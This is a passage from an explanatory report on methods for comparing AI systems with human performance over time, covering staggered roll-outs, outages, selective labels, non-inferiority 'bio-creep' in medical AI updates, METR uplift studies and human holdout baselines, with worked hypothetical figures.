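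Organisations often introduce a system in stages, so at each stage evaluators can compare people who have it with people still waiting for it, whose results show what would have happened without it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used the staggered introduction of an AI assistant among 5,179 customer support agents and found that the assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14% on average. For years, economists often analysed staged introductions with a standard regression that also uses people who already have the system as a comparison group, even though their results don't show what would have happened without it.

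The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon identified the problem in work he published in a journal in 2021. Goodman-Bacon (2019) explains in *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of many small comparisons, each between a group that changes its status and a group that does not. In some of them, the group that doesn't change consists of earlier adopters. Suppose that two sites would each have kept solving 70 of every 100 cases without a system, and that performance at the early site later slips because its staff are losing skill.

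| Cases solved per 100 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site (adopts in 2023) | 70 | 76 | 74 |
| Late site (adopts in 2025) | 70 | 70 | 76 |

From 2022 to 2024, the early site gains 6 and the late site, still without the system, gains nothing, so the estimated benefit of 6 is correct. From 2024 to 2026, the late site gains 6 while the early site loses 2, so the regression estimates a benefit of 8. It weights the two comparisons equally here, giving an overall estimate of 7. The system's true benefit was 6 and then 4 at the early site and 6 at the late site, an average of 5.3. The early site's decline therefore makes the system look more useful than it was.

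If staff had instead got better at using the system, the regression would underestimate the true average. For example, if the early site had risen to 78 in 2026, the second comparison would give 4 and the regression would give 5, but the true average was 6.7.

Goodman-Bacon describes several remedies, most of which compare new adopters only with sites that have yet to adopt. But the comparison sites eventually adopt too, which leaves the last adopters with no comparison. In the example, an evaluator could keep the correct estimate of 6 from 2024, but would have no reliable way to tell whether the early site's later slip came from the system or from something that affected every site. *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) states the general rule that once every site has adopted, the method cannot recover the effect from that point on without further assumptions. A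 staggered roll-out therefore measures early effects much better than slow ones such as deskilling.

### Switching the system on and off

In an on/off crossover, the same people work with the system in some periods and without it in others, as the Polish doctors did in early 2022. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in ability between people cannot distort the result. But the comparison is only valid if one period doesn't affect the next. Drug trials handle this with a washout, a break long enough for the first drug to leave the body.

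Deskilling is a carryover effect, and nobody knows how long it takes to wash out. Suppose that staff who had stayed in practice would solve 70% of cases, and that today's staff solve 76% with the system and 67% without it. A crossover trial would find a benefit of 9 points, but the benefit over maintained skill is only 6. Suppose also that the 3-point loss would halve with every two months of unaided work. About 2.5 points would remain after two weeks and 1.5 after two months. Discarding data from the first two weeks of each unaided period would therefore remove most of the effect of confusion over old tools and procedures, but very little of the effect of lost skill.

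Staff also relearn the work during a longer break from the AI, so their results may approach the maintained-skill baseline. But newcomers who never learned the work will still be far from it.

Frequent switching also affects the result. Staff who spend every other week without the system get much more unaided practice than colleagues who always have it, so their unaided scores will overestimate how well those colleagues would do without it.

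Evaluators can detect carryover if they start early enough, by giving half the staff the system in the first period and the other half the system in the second. In the first period, the half without the system has never used it, so their work provides a clean unaided result. If the other half later does worse than this without the system, the difference is a sign of carryover. After five years of use, however, everyone brings carryover into the trial, and no ordering of the periods will reveal it. The method De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille present in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* for effects that build up over time has a similar limit, because it needs at least one group that never receives the treatment.

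### Outages and bans

Staff cannot prepare for an unexpected outage or save their easiest cases for that day. An outage therefore shows how today's staff perform without the system, though the disruption itself may lower their performance. It cannot show how people performed before the system was introduced.

Suppose support agents resolved 2.0 issues an hour before they had an AI assistant, 2.4 with it, and 1.9 during outages. Comparing 1.9 with 2.0 suggests they have lost some skill. But if half-finished chats and confusion about the fault lowered their rate by 0.2, their present unaided baseline is 2.1, and they have improved. An evaluator can look for disruption by plotting the results against the time since the outage began, because confusion, unlike lost skill, should fade within hours. Two other distortions are harder to remove. Staff may put off difficult work until the system returns,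 which makes their results look better, and overloaded systems may fail at the busiest times.

In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, agents were more productive during outages than before the assistant was introduced. The gains were largest among those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* takes this as evidence against deskilling. Outages would normally lower productivity through disruption alone, so a gain despite the disruption is encouraging. But the assistant helped novices most, and they would probably have improved without it, as trainee endoscopists do.

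*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with an AI assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but the paper leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research. Outage logs would be an easy place to start studying both.

Governments can also cause outages, as Italy's data protection authority did when it blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using the activity of more than 8,000 people on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days, then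 returned to normal over the next three.

The estimate is very imprecise. The average chance was 2.4% a day and the fall was 1.2 points, but given the published standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. Three broader measures of the same programmers' activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the two business days after the ban.

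The quick recovery doesn't prove that programmers had kept their skills either. Kreitmeir and Raschky built a synthetic control for Italy from other EU countries and found that the ban increased the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so many programmers may have regained access to ChatGPT. The researchers suspect that the time people spent getting around the block caused the initial drop. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had had time to forget how to work without it, and a similar ban now would test something quite different.

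### Giving more weight to the few unaided cases

In many workplaces, staff still handle a few cases without the system, but these are rarely typical. Off-policy evaluation corrects for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that staff seldom handle unaided. It uses records made under one policy, meaning the rule that decides who or what handles each case, to estimate the results of another. Each unaided case is weighted by one divided by its probability of being handled unaided. If staff handle 1% of a certain kind of case without the system, each of those cases counts 100 times.

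In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 8,000 are routine and 2,000 are hard. Staff handle a random 10% of the routine cases and a random 1% of the hard ones without AI.

| | Handled unaided | Correct | Weight | Correct after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 760 | 10 | 7,600 |
| Hard | 20 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |

The raw unaided accuracy is 772 out of 820, or 94%. After weighting, it is 8,800 out of 10,000, or 88%, which is the better estimate of how staff would do if they handled everything. But this estimate depends heavily on 20 hard cases. One more correct answer among them would raise it by a point, and the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 4.5 points either way.

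If staff handled none of the hard cases unaided, weighting would not help, because there would be no such cases to weight. The evaluator could say only that unaided accuracy lies between 76% (if staff would get every hard case wrong) and 96% (if they would get every one right). That range does not account for sampling error. If the system handled every case, the data would contain no information about unaided work.

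In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) therefore assume overlap, meaning that every kind of case sometimes comes with AI help and sometimes without it. They combine the weights with a model that predicts each case's result from its recorded features, which can make the estimate more precise. But where nobody works unaided, the model can only extrapolate from other kinds of cases.

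Evaluators must also know how each case was assigned. One advantage of a holdout is that cases are assigned at random, so evaluators know the assignment probabilities exactly. If staff choose, as the German radiologists did in PRAIM, evaluators have to estimate those probabilities from records that may omit something that influenced the choice.

The result is a present unaided baseline for the people who handled the unaided cases. If the whole staff takes turns, the baseline includes people who are out of practice. If a small specialist team handles all the unaided cases, its members practise every day, and their results may be closer to the maintained-skill baseline than to what the rest of the staff could do unaided.

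### Outcomes that depend on the decision

So far, the evaluator could see how each case turned out. But often the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the outcome. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty. It matters wherever people screen others in or out, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Colonoscopy has a version of it, because a growth that the doctor never noticed does not appear in the records.

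D'Amour encountered this problem while advising a company that made small loans, and describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). When a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. When the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The company could therefore tell whether a stricter system would save money, but not whether a more lenient one would make money.

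One solution uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose that two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to return to court. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. An algorithm then picks out the ten people with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90, and eight of those ten had failed to return. If the court had detained those ten as well, it would have released 80 people, the same number as the strict judge, and only ten would have failed to return instead of 12. This comparison uses only observed outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention several studies that use such differences, including one by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018).

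The comparison requires judges who disagree. If every judge follows the same risk score, lenient judges will stop releasing people it rates as dangerous, and no one will find out whether the score was right about them.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that ordinary corrections for a biased sample often fail here, even if the records contain everything the experts knew. It proposes filling some of the gaps with decisions on which experts consistently agree. This could work well when the experts are independent, but, as in radiology, their agreement is weaker evidence once they all use the same software.

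A judge may also notice things that nobody records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible results for the algorithm instead of a single figure. A single figure requires assuming that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of a visible outcome.

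### Comparing a judge, an algorithm and the two together

Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found a way around part of the problem. The court randomly chooses the cases in which the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation, and the judge makes every decision. The judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to offend, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well. Nobody can count errors of the second kind, but randomisation makes it possible to work out how the AI changes the number of these errors, as these invented figures show.

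| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 610 |
| Released, offended | 100 | 80 |
| Had to pay bail, so outcome if released unknown | 300 | 310 |

Because chance formed the groups, both contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. With AI, the judge released ten more of them. The judge must therefore have demanded bail from ten fewer. In general:

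unnecessary bail with AI − unnecessary bail without AI = well-behaved people released without AI − well-behaved people released with AI

The judge with AI also released 20 fewer people who offended, so AI prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases. The total number of errors in each group is still unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to interim trial data on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Showing the judge the scores made no significant difference to the number of errors.

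They also asked how the algorithm would have done alone. It never made a decision, but anyone can run it on old cases. In the group without recommendations, the judge released 195 people for whom the algorithm would have required bail, and their behaviour is on record. Another 89 people had to pay bail although the algorithm would have released them without it, and how they would have behaved in that case is unknown.

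New violent crime occurred in 5% of all cases. At that rate, about 185 of the 195 people committed no violent crime, so the algorithm would have been wrong about them, while the judge was wrong about the other ten. Even if the algorithm was right about all 89 unknown people, it would still have made 86 more errors than the judge (185 − 10 − 89). In the full analysis, which uses both groups and allows for chance, the algorithm alone would also have misclassified significantly more people on this measure. A large language model did worse than the judge too, though models have improved greatly since that 2024 analysis.

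Whether a decision counts as "wrong" here depends only on what the person would do if released without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the best decision may also depend on what the person would do if bail were required, since requiring it achieves little if someone will offend either way.

The human side of this comparison is a present unaided baseline, and it assumes that recommendations in earlier cases do not affect later decisions. To make this assumption more plausible, the researchers used only first arrests. But a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may still think differently about cases that come without one. D'Amour notes that an evaluator cannot rerun human decisions on old cases the way one can rerun an algorithm. In 2030, a court could try a new algorithm on this year's cases, but it could not find out how this year's judge would have decided them unaided.

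Reliance on AI can make the results look more precise. As the judge agrees with the algorithm more often, fewer cases fall into the unknown group, so the range of possible results for the algorithm alone narrows. If the judge has stopped disagreeing, the evaluator will get a narrow range around zero because the comparison is between the algorithm and someone who copies it.

### When a warning prevents the evidence

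A warning system creates another kind of missing outcome. Suppose hospital software warns that 100 patients' blood pressure is about to fall dangerously, and that without treatment this would happen to 60 of them. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 45 of the 60 cases, so the records show 100 warnings and 15 patients with low blood pressure. A manager who checks the warnings against the records will count 85 false alarms instead of the true 40, and this overcount grows as treatment prevents more cases.

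Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that prediction models could become victims of their own success in this way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses septic shock as an example and also describes the opposite error. Suppose a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a group of patients, and the hospital reserves a scarce life-support machine for people with at least a 10% chance. Without the machine, these patients die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a zero chance of survival for this group. The model looks accurate, and nobody discovers that the machine might have saved some of them.

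Retraining can also worsen the first kind of error, because the new version learns that patients with obvious warning signs usually do well. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a 2023 simulation of this by Vaid and colleagues, which used data on 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, after one round of retraining, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the predicted problem whom a model correctly clears. A model for predicting death that was built after a hospital had already been using one for kidney injury lost 8% to 15%. Two models in use at once reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

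The same records are no better for judging people. A doctor who would have spotted the danger unaided gets no credit, because the software gave its warning first and the patient recovered. To compare the doctor with the software, a hospital would need to know what the doctor thought before the warning appeared and what would have happened without treatment.

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which patients' care the predictions influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest models that predict what will happen to a patient under a particular treatment or no treatment. Building these from ordinary records again requires overlap. If staff treat every patient the software flags, there are no untreated high-risk patients to learn from, and a hospital could hardly withhold treatment to create some. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend trials that randomly assign hospitals or wards to use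 the model or go without it. Comparing how patients fare in the two groups avoids the problem because nobody has to decide whether a particular warning was correct.

### What each method can estimate

| Method | Main assumption | Baseline estimated | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical control | Nothing else important has changed | Pre-AI | Patients, tasks and records change |
| Interrupted time series | The old trend would have continued | Maintained-skill | The projection gets less certain every year |
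| Difference-in-differences or synthetic control | Adopters and non-adopters would have changed alike | Maintained-skill | Non-adopters lose skill or quietly use AI |
| Staggered roll-out | Sites still waiting show what would have happened | Maintained-skill | Declining early adopters serve as controls, or no site is left waiting |
| On/off crossover | One period does not affect the next | Present unaided | Lost skill outlasts the break, so the result says little about maintained skill |
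| Outage | Failures are unrelated to workload, and staff do not postpone hard cases | Present unaided, minus disruption | Evaluators mistake disruption for lost skill |
| Reweighting logged decisions | Staff handle some of every kind of case unaided, for recorded reasons | Present unaided | Some kinds of case always go to the AI |
| Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers | Both see similar cases | Present unaided, if they work without AI | Everyone follows the same system |
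| Randomly showing AI recommendations | Earlier recommendations do not affect later decisions | Present unaided | The judge's own decisions come to resemble the AI's |
| Checking warnings against outcomes | Warnings do not change what happens | None (tests the system against a fixed standard) | Successful treatment looks like a false alarm |

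## Judging each new system against the last one

An organisation with no usable human results can still compare its new AI system with the old one. A hospital can run both on this year's patients, and nobody has to work without AI. But even if the old system was as good as doctors, there are weaknesses in concluding that a new system that matches it must be as good as doctors too. Drug regulators know these weaknesses well, because for many diseases they can no longer compare a new drug with no treatment.

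### Drug trials without a placebo

The simplest way to test a drug is to give some patients a placebo, a dummy treatment. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline, calls this generally inappropriate when an existing treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm. In those cases, researchers usually run a non-inferiority test against the existing drug. They set a margin in advance for how much worse the new drug can be, then estimate how much worse it is. The new drug passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for that estimate lies below the margin.

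Suppose the old drug cures 60% of patients and a placebo cured 50% in earlier trials. The old drug's effect is 10 percentage points, which the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) calls M1. The margin cannot be larger than M1, because a new drug more than 10 points worse than the old one would be worse than a placebo. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin, M2, to preserve a worthwhile part of the benefit. If M2 is 5 points, a new drug that is 3 points worse, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.5, passes even though the trial has shown it to be inferior. The FDA gives a similar example. Passing means that the new drug works, but it may not work as well as the old one.

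Even the weaker claim depends on the constancy assumption, that the old drug still beats a placebo by as much as it once did. Researchers cannot check this without a placebo group in the trial. If bacteria have become resistant and the old drug now beats a placebo by only 3 points, a new drug that is 4 points worse than the old one could pass despite being 1 point worse than a placebo.

The trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. A trial that finds a difference has shown that it can detect one, but when two drugs look alike, both may work, neither may work, or the researchers may have run the trial badly. If many patients forget their pills, the difference between the drugs shrinks, so a bad drug can pass because the trial was careless. E 10 lists depression and angina among the conditions for which effective drugs often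 fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials.

Software trials can fail in the same way. If doctors ignore the marks of both the old and the new version, their results will be similar with either. A new version could also easily match a poor predecessor, such as the hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases.

### How small losses add up

The colonoscopy devices at the VA raised the adenoma detection rate by about 4.9 points, to 54.9%. Suppose that the VA replaces its devices every few years and accepts any replacement that a trial shows to be less than 2 points worse than the current one. If each replacement loses almost the full 2 points, the rate after n replacements is about:

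54.9 − 2n

After three replacements the rate is 48.9%, below the roughly 50.0% that the VA could have expected with no device. After five it is 44.9%, a total fall of 10 points, although every device passed its test.

Chance affects which devices pass. In a trial with 20,000 examinations per device, the estimated loss must be below about 1 point for the confidence interval to stay under the margin. A device that is truly 1 point worse will therefore pass about half the time. One that is 2 points worse will pass one time in 40. But if manufacturers submitted 40 such devices, there would be a 64% chance of at least one passing.

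Losing the full 10 points would take very bad luck in trials of this size. Losing about a point with each replacement is more plausible, and five such replacements would cancel the whole benefit.

A relative margin can erase a benefit even faster. The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI than with two radiologists. If a health service applied the same margin to the next version of the software, it could accept a rise from the current version's 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women to 1.86, which is more than the 1.76 with two radiologists.

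### Simulating updates to medical AI

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argued that it is a greater danger for software than for drugs because manufacturers can change software quickly and easily. They may release a worse version by accident, for instance by fitting it too closely to old data, or deliberately, to make the product simpler or cheaper.

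A simulation study compared six policies for approving updates to a diagnostic program. A new version was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity, and better on at least one of them. In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Each trade looked reasonable, but after two updates both measures had fallen by 1.25 points.

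The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. In the last simulation, the developer kept retraining the program on a growing set of patients, so new versions tended to be better.

| A new version is compared with | Versions slowly worsen: final | Versions improve, then fall and rise: final | Retraining on more data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (approve everything) | Useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
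| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Every approved version, with a cap on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, with a looser cap after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed sensitivity to slide by about 7 points. Using only the original as the baseline prevented that slide, but a program that had improved a great deal could then lose much of the gain and still match the original. An organisation that compares its AI only with the human staff of 2021 runs the same risk. If the AI was once 10 points better than they were, it could lose 9 of those points and still count as better than humans.

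The two policies that compared each version with every earlier one controlled both problems. They treated the risk of a wrong approval as a budget, which each test used up and the developer later regained. But they delayed updates, and with retraining on more data, average sensitivity was 1.5 points lower than under the latest-version policy and almost 10 points lower than with no checks, though all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% or 96%.

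These are simulations, and most of them assumed that patients stayed the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of old and new versions change over time, one of the careful policies averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. The earlier guarantees hold only while the data keep the same distribution. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. Feng and colleagues suggested that experts could review a product thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

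### What manufacturers may change without asking

The simulations were a response to a 2019 FDA proposal. Until then, the agency had approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed later changes separately. It proposed letting companies describe in advance the changes they expected to make and how they would check them. Once the FDA agreed to a company's plan, the company could release updates that followed it without further review.

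Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A predetermined change control plan, as the FDA calls it, describes the planned changes and how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

The law also prevents performance losses from a device's updates from lowering the standard for its competitors. Most medical AI enters the American market because its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which may itself have entered by comparison with an older one. If the device on sale has a change control plan, the maker of the new product must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, before any updates under the plan. Whether the updated device itself gets worse depends on the tests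 in its plan, and the simulations suggest that testing against only the latest version is not enough to prevent a decline.

### "Equal to doctors in 2021"

Comparing every new version with the first one can stop the software from drifting, but the claim that it matches doctors still depends on a comparison made years ago. The full argument is:

new AI − doctors = (new AI − old AI) + (old AI − doctors)

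An evaluator can measure the first difference on the right this year. The second comes from 2021, so using it now assumes it has not changed since.

Suppose that in 2021 the old AI caught 82% of cancers and doctors caught 80%. By 2026 the hospital has new scanners that suit the old AI less well, so it catches only 79%, while the new AI catches 80%. Suppose also that doctors who had stayed in practice would still catch 80%, but today's doctors are out of practice and would catch only 75% unaided. The new AI then has no lead over doctors who had stayed in practice and a 5-point lead over today's doctors. Adding its 1-point gain over the old AI to the old AI's 2-point lead in 2021 gives a 3-point lead, which is wrong for both groups.

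If doctors lose skill, the constancy assumption fails only for the present unaided baseline. Changes in patients, equipment or tasks can make it fail for both baselines, unless those changes affect the AI and the doctors equally.

Researchers who track AI progress face the same difficulty. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The blog post *cyborg evals* argues that METR cannot simply extend the measure by timing today's engineers on new, longer tasks, because most engineers now depend on AI. Its hypothetical example is a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and would take them 20 now.

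An error in the human times can distort the estimated time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while their doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This result may not hold for the problem in *cyborg evals*. If slower engineers timed only the new, long tasks, the error would mainly affect the newest models and make progress look faster than it was.

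### Timing people with a newer and an older model

In METR's fixed-task pilot of 30 November 2026, nobody worked without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

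The design estimates how much people gain on this task by switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Participants didn't have to give up AI, which many developers had refused to do in METR's earlier trial, and they couldn't withhold the tasks that AI would help with most.

The ratio comes from a single task and depends on the target, so it is not a general measure of how much better Fable 5 is. If progress on the script had almost stopped after four hours, Fable 5 could save several hours while producing a program barely faster. The measure also counts active human time, so a model that works alone for longer could look quicker even if the job finished no sooner.

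Multiplying such ratios to estimate how much faster people are than they were without AI also compounds the errors in each ratio. If four successive upgrades each made people 1.8 times as fast, the total would be 1.8⁴, or about 10.5 times. If each ratio had a confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.7 and the errors were independent, the interval for the total would run from about 5 to 24. Errors in the same direction are worse. If every ratio were 20% too high because the researchers had picked tasks that suited the newer model, the total would be about twice the true figure.

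The ratios would also have to describe the same work. METR has shown that uplift can differ greatly between the tasks people did before AI and those they choose with it. Multiplying a ratio from fine-tuning scripts by one from bug fixes does not give the uplift for either. The chain must also start with a ratio between some early model and no AI at all, which a pilot of this kind cannot supply.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a way to avoid multiplying. Researchers would estimate once how long each task would have taken a person without AI in 2022, then time people doing it with each new model. They might estimate 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, for example. Testing each new model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000. Errors would no longer build up from one model to the next, but if the interpreter would really have taken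 40 hours, every model's measured uplift on that task would be double the true figure.

### When the last system is the right comparison

A direct comparison is enough for a hospital that only has to choose between two AI products. It uses current data and takes little work when the hospital can run both systems on the same cases. Many updates, especially from one generation of AI models to the next, are large improvements, so a slow decline is mostly a concern with small changes and cheaper replacements.

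Old software has an advantage over people as a baseline because its performance does not decline with disuse. A hospital that keeps a working copy of its 2021 system can run it on this year's scans and measure whether five updates have improved or worsened results overall. This works less well for systems that people use interactively, since a doctor who has spent years with newer versions may use the old one differently. The comparison may also be impossible if the supplier runs the software on its own computers and has withdrawn the old version. A buyer who wants to make this comparison later should secure access to the old version before the first upgrade. To find out whether AI still beats unaided work, the hospital would also need some people who work without it.

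## Keeping a human baseline on purpose

A hospital that wants to compare its AI with unaided staff in 2031 has to prepare now, because it won't be able to measure its 2026 staff later. It can keep a holdout, a share of cases or sites that go without the AI. It can also have staff work unaided at set times, or store test cases with people's answers. For some tasks, it can describe how a competent person would behave and test the AI against that description.

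| Method | What it preserves | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout of cases | Present unaided baseline | Some people go without the system | Staff apply what the system has taught them |
| Holdout of sites | Maintained-skill baseline | More people go without it, for longer | Staff change jobs or use AI privately |
| Scheduled unaided work and tests | Present unaided baseline, and some of the skill itself | Staff time and weaker results on those days | Staff prepare for the test |
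| Stored cases and answers | Pre-AI baseline | Collecting answers and waiting for outcomes | The AI has trained on the cases, or they no longer resemble current work |
| Written model of a competent person | A fixed standard | Research to build and check the model | The model behaves unlike a competent person |

### Withholding the system from some cases

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the size of a holdout used to retrain a risk score. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so a version retrained on their records would underestimate the danger to similar women. The researchers propose that doctors treat a random group without seeing any scores, and that developers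 train the next version on that group alone.

A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate, but more women go without the current one. The total cost is:

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number in the holdout, k₁ is the average loss per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average loss per patient with a score trained on n patients. The loss could be, for instance, the number who fall ill.

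Suppose that 10% of 10,000 patients would fall ill without a score, and 6% would with a perfect one. With a score trained on n patients, the share who fall ill is 6% plus 1,000/n percentage points.

| Patients in the holdout | Ill in the holdout | Ill among the rest | Total ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 760 | 810 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 557 | 717 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 310 | 810 |

The best holdout size here is about 1,600 patients, or 16% of the total. With four times as many patients, the best size would only double, so the holdout would fall to 8%.

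### How many unaided cases are enough

A holdout that measures staff has to be large enough to reveal a change in their performance. Suppose that an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 24%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of unaided examinations needed in each period is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.28 − 0.24)² ≈ 1,900

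The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall half as large, from 28% to 26%, would take about 7,700 examinations in each period. Both sample sizes assume that examinations are independent, so the evaluator will need more if different doctors work in the two periods.

An organisation of any size would need the same 1,900 colonoscopies. That is less than 1% of the roughly 240,000 that the VA performs each year, but more than the 1,550 or so that one of its 155 units performs on average. Small clinics would therefore have to pool their results, and even a large hospital could not use this method to detect such a fall in a single doctor.

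Given the VA's gain of about 4.9 points, 1,900 examinations without devices would leave about 93 fewer patients with an adenoma found, and more if the doctors have lost skill. If the VA had instead kept ten units permanently without devices, they would perform about 15,500 examinations and find adenomas in about 760 fewer patients each year, about eight times the reduction from one round of 1,900 examinations. But the permanent holdout would estimate the maintained-skill baseline, because doctors at those units would keep practicing without devices.

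### The people who go without

The obvious objection to a holdout is that some patients get worse care so that others can learn something. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that this "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that the alternatives are worse because an inaccurate score harms everyone who receives it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that without a holdout the total harm from inaccurate scores grows in proportion to the number of patients, N. With a well-chosen holdout and frequent enough updates, it grows only as N^(2/3), so ten times as many patients would mean about 4.6 times the harm.

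Their argument doesn't apply where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without the system. They consider a holdout easier to justify for something like tooth decay, where existing practice often works well and mistakes are rarely disastrous.

It also applies only partly to a holdout that measures staff. Retraining a score on the holdout directly improves the care of later patients, but measuring staff helps nobody unless someone acts on the result. The objection succeeds if no result would change what the hospital does, so the hospital should decide in advance how it would respond if unaided performance fell by a given amount, such as by restoring regular practice or replacing the system.

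Another reply is that the hospital doesn't know whether the system is still better. This is a strong reply for the Polish centres, whose figures are consistent with the software helping or making no difference. It is much weaker at the VA, where a randomised comparison showed a clear gain.

Sometimes a human baseline can be kept without taking the system away from anyone. For example, radiologists can record their opinion before seeing the AI's. This works less well for colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice.

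Holdouts can also fail because staff learn how the system behaves and apply what they learn to cases handled without it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate staff handle the holdout, though they do not consider the problem serious for retraining. For an evaluator of human performance, its seriousness depends on which baseline they want. What staff have learned from the system is part of their current unaided performance, but it would distort an estimate of how they would perform if the system had never been introduced. Using separate staff would avoid that distortion, but the evaluator would learn little about the staff who use the system.

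### Scheduled unaided work and tests

Working without the system on certain days gives staff practice and gives the evaluator data. If everyone follows the same schedule, the results fairly represent the staff for as long as the schedule continues. The EDITH breast screening trial will produce data like this, but only until the trial ends.

A yearly test is cheaper, and British mammogram readers and airline pilots already take regular tests. But people prepare for tests. Suppose a clinic's doctors found adenomas in 28% of examinations before they had AI and would find them in 24% if it failed today. They practise without it for two weeks before the test and reach 27%. The clinic records a loss of one percentage point, but the loss during an unexpected outage would be four. The practice is worthwhile, but the score measures how well the doctors work just after practising, not how well they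 would work without AI during most of the year.

The clinic can avoid this by choosing unaided days at random and announcing each one that morning. It should analyse the first few hours separately, since people relearn old skills quickly. It should also stop staff from moving difficult cases to another day.

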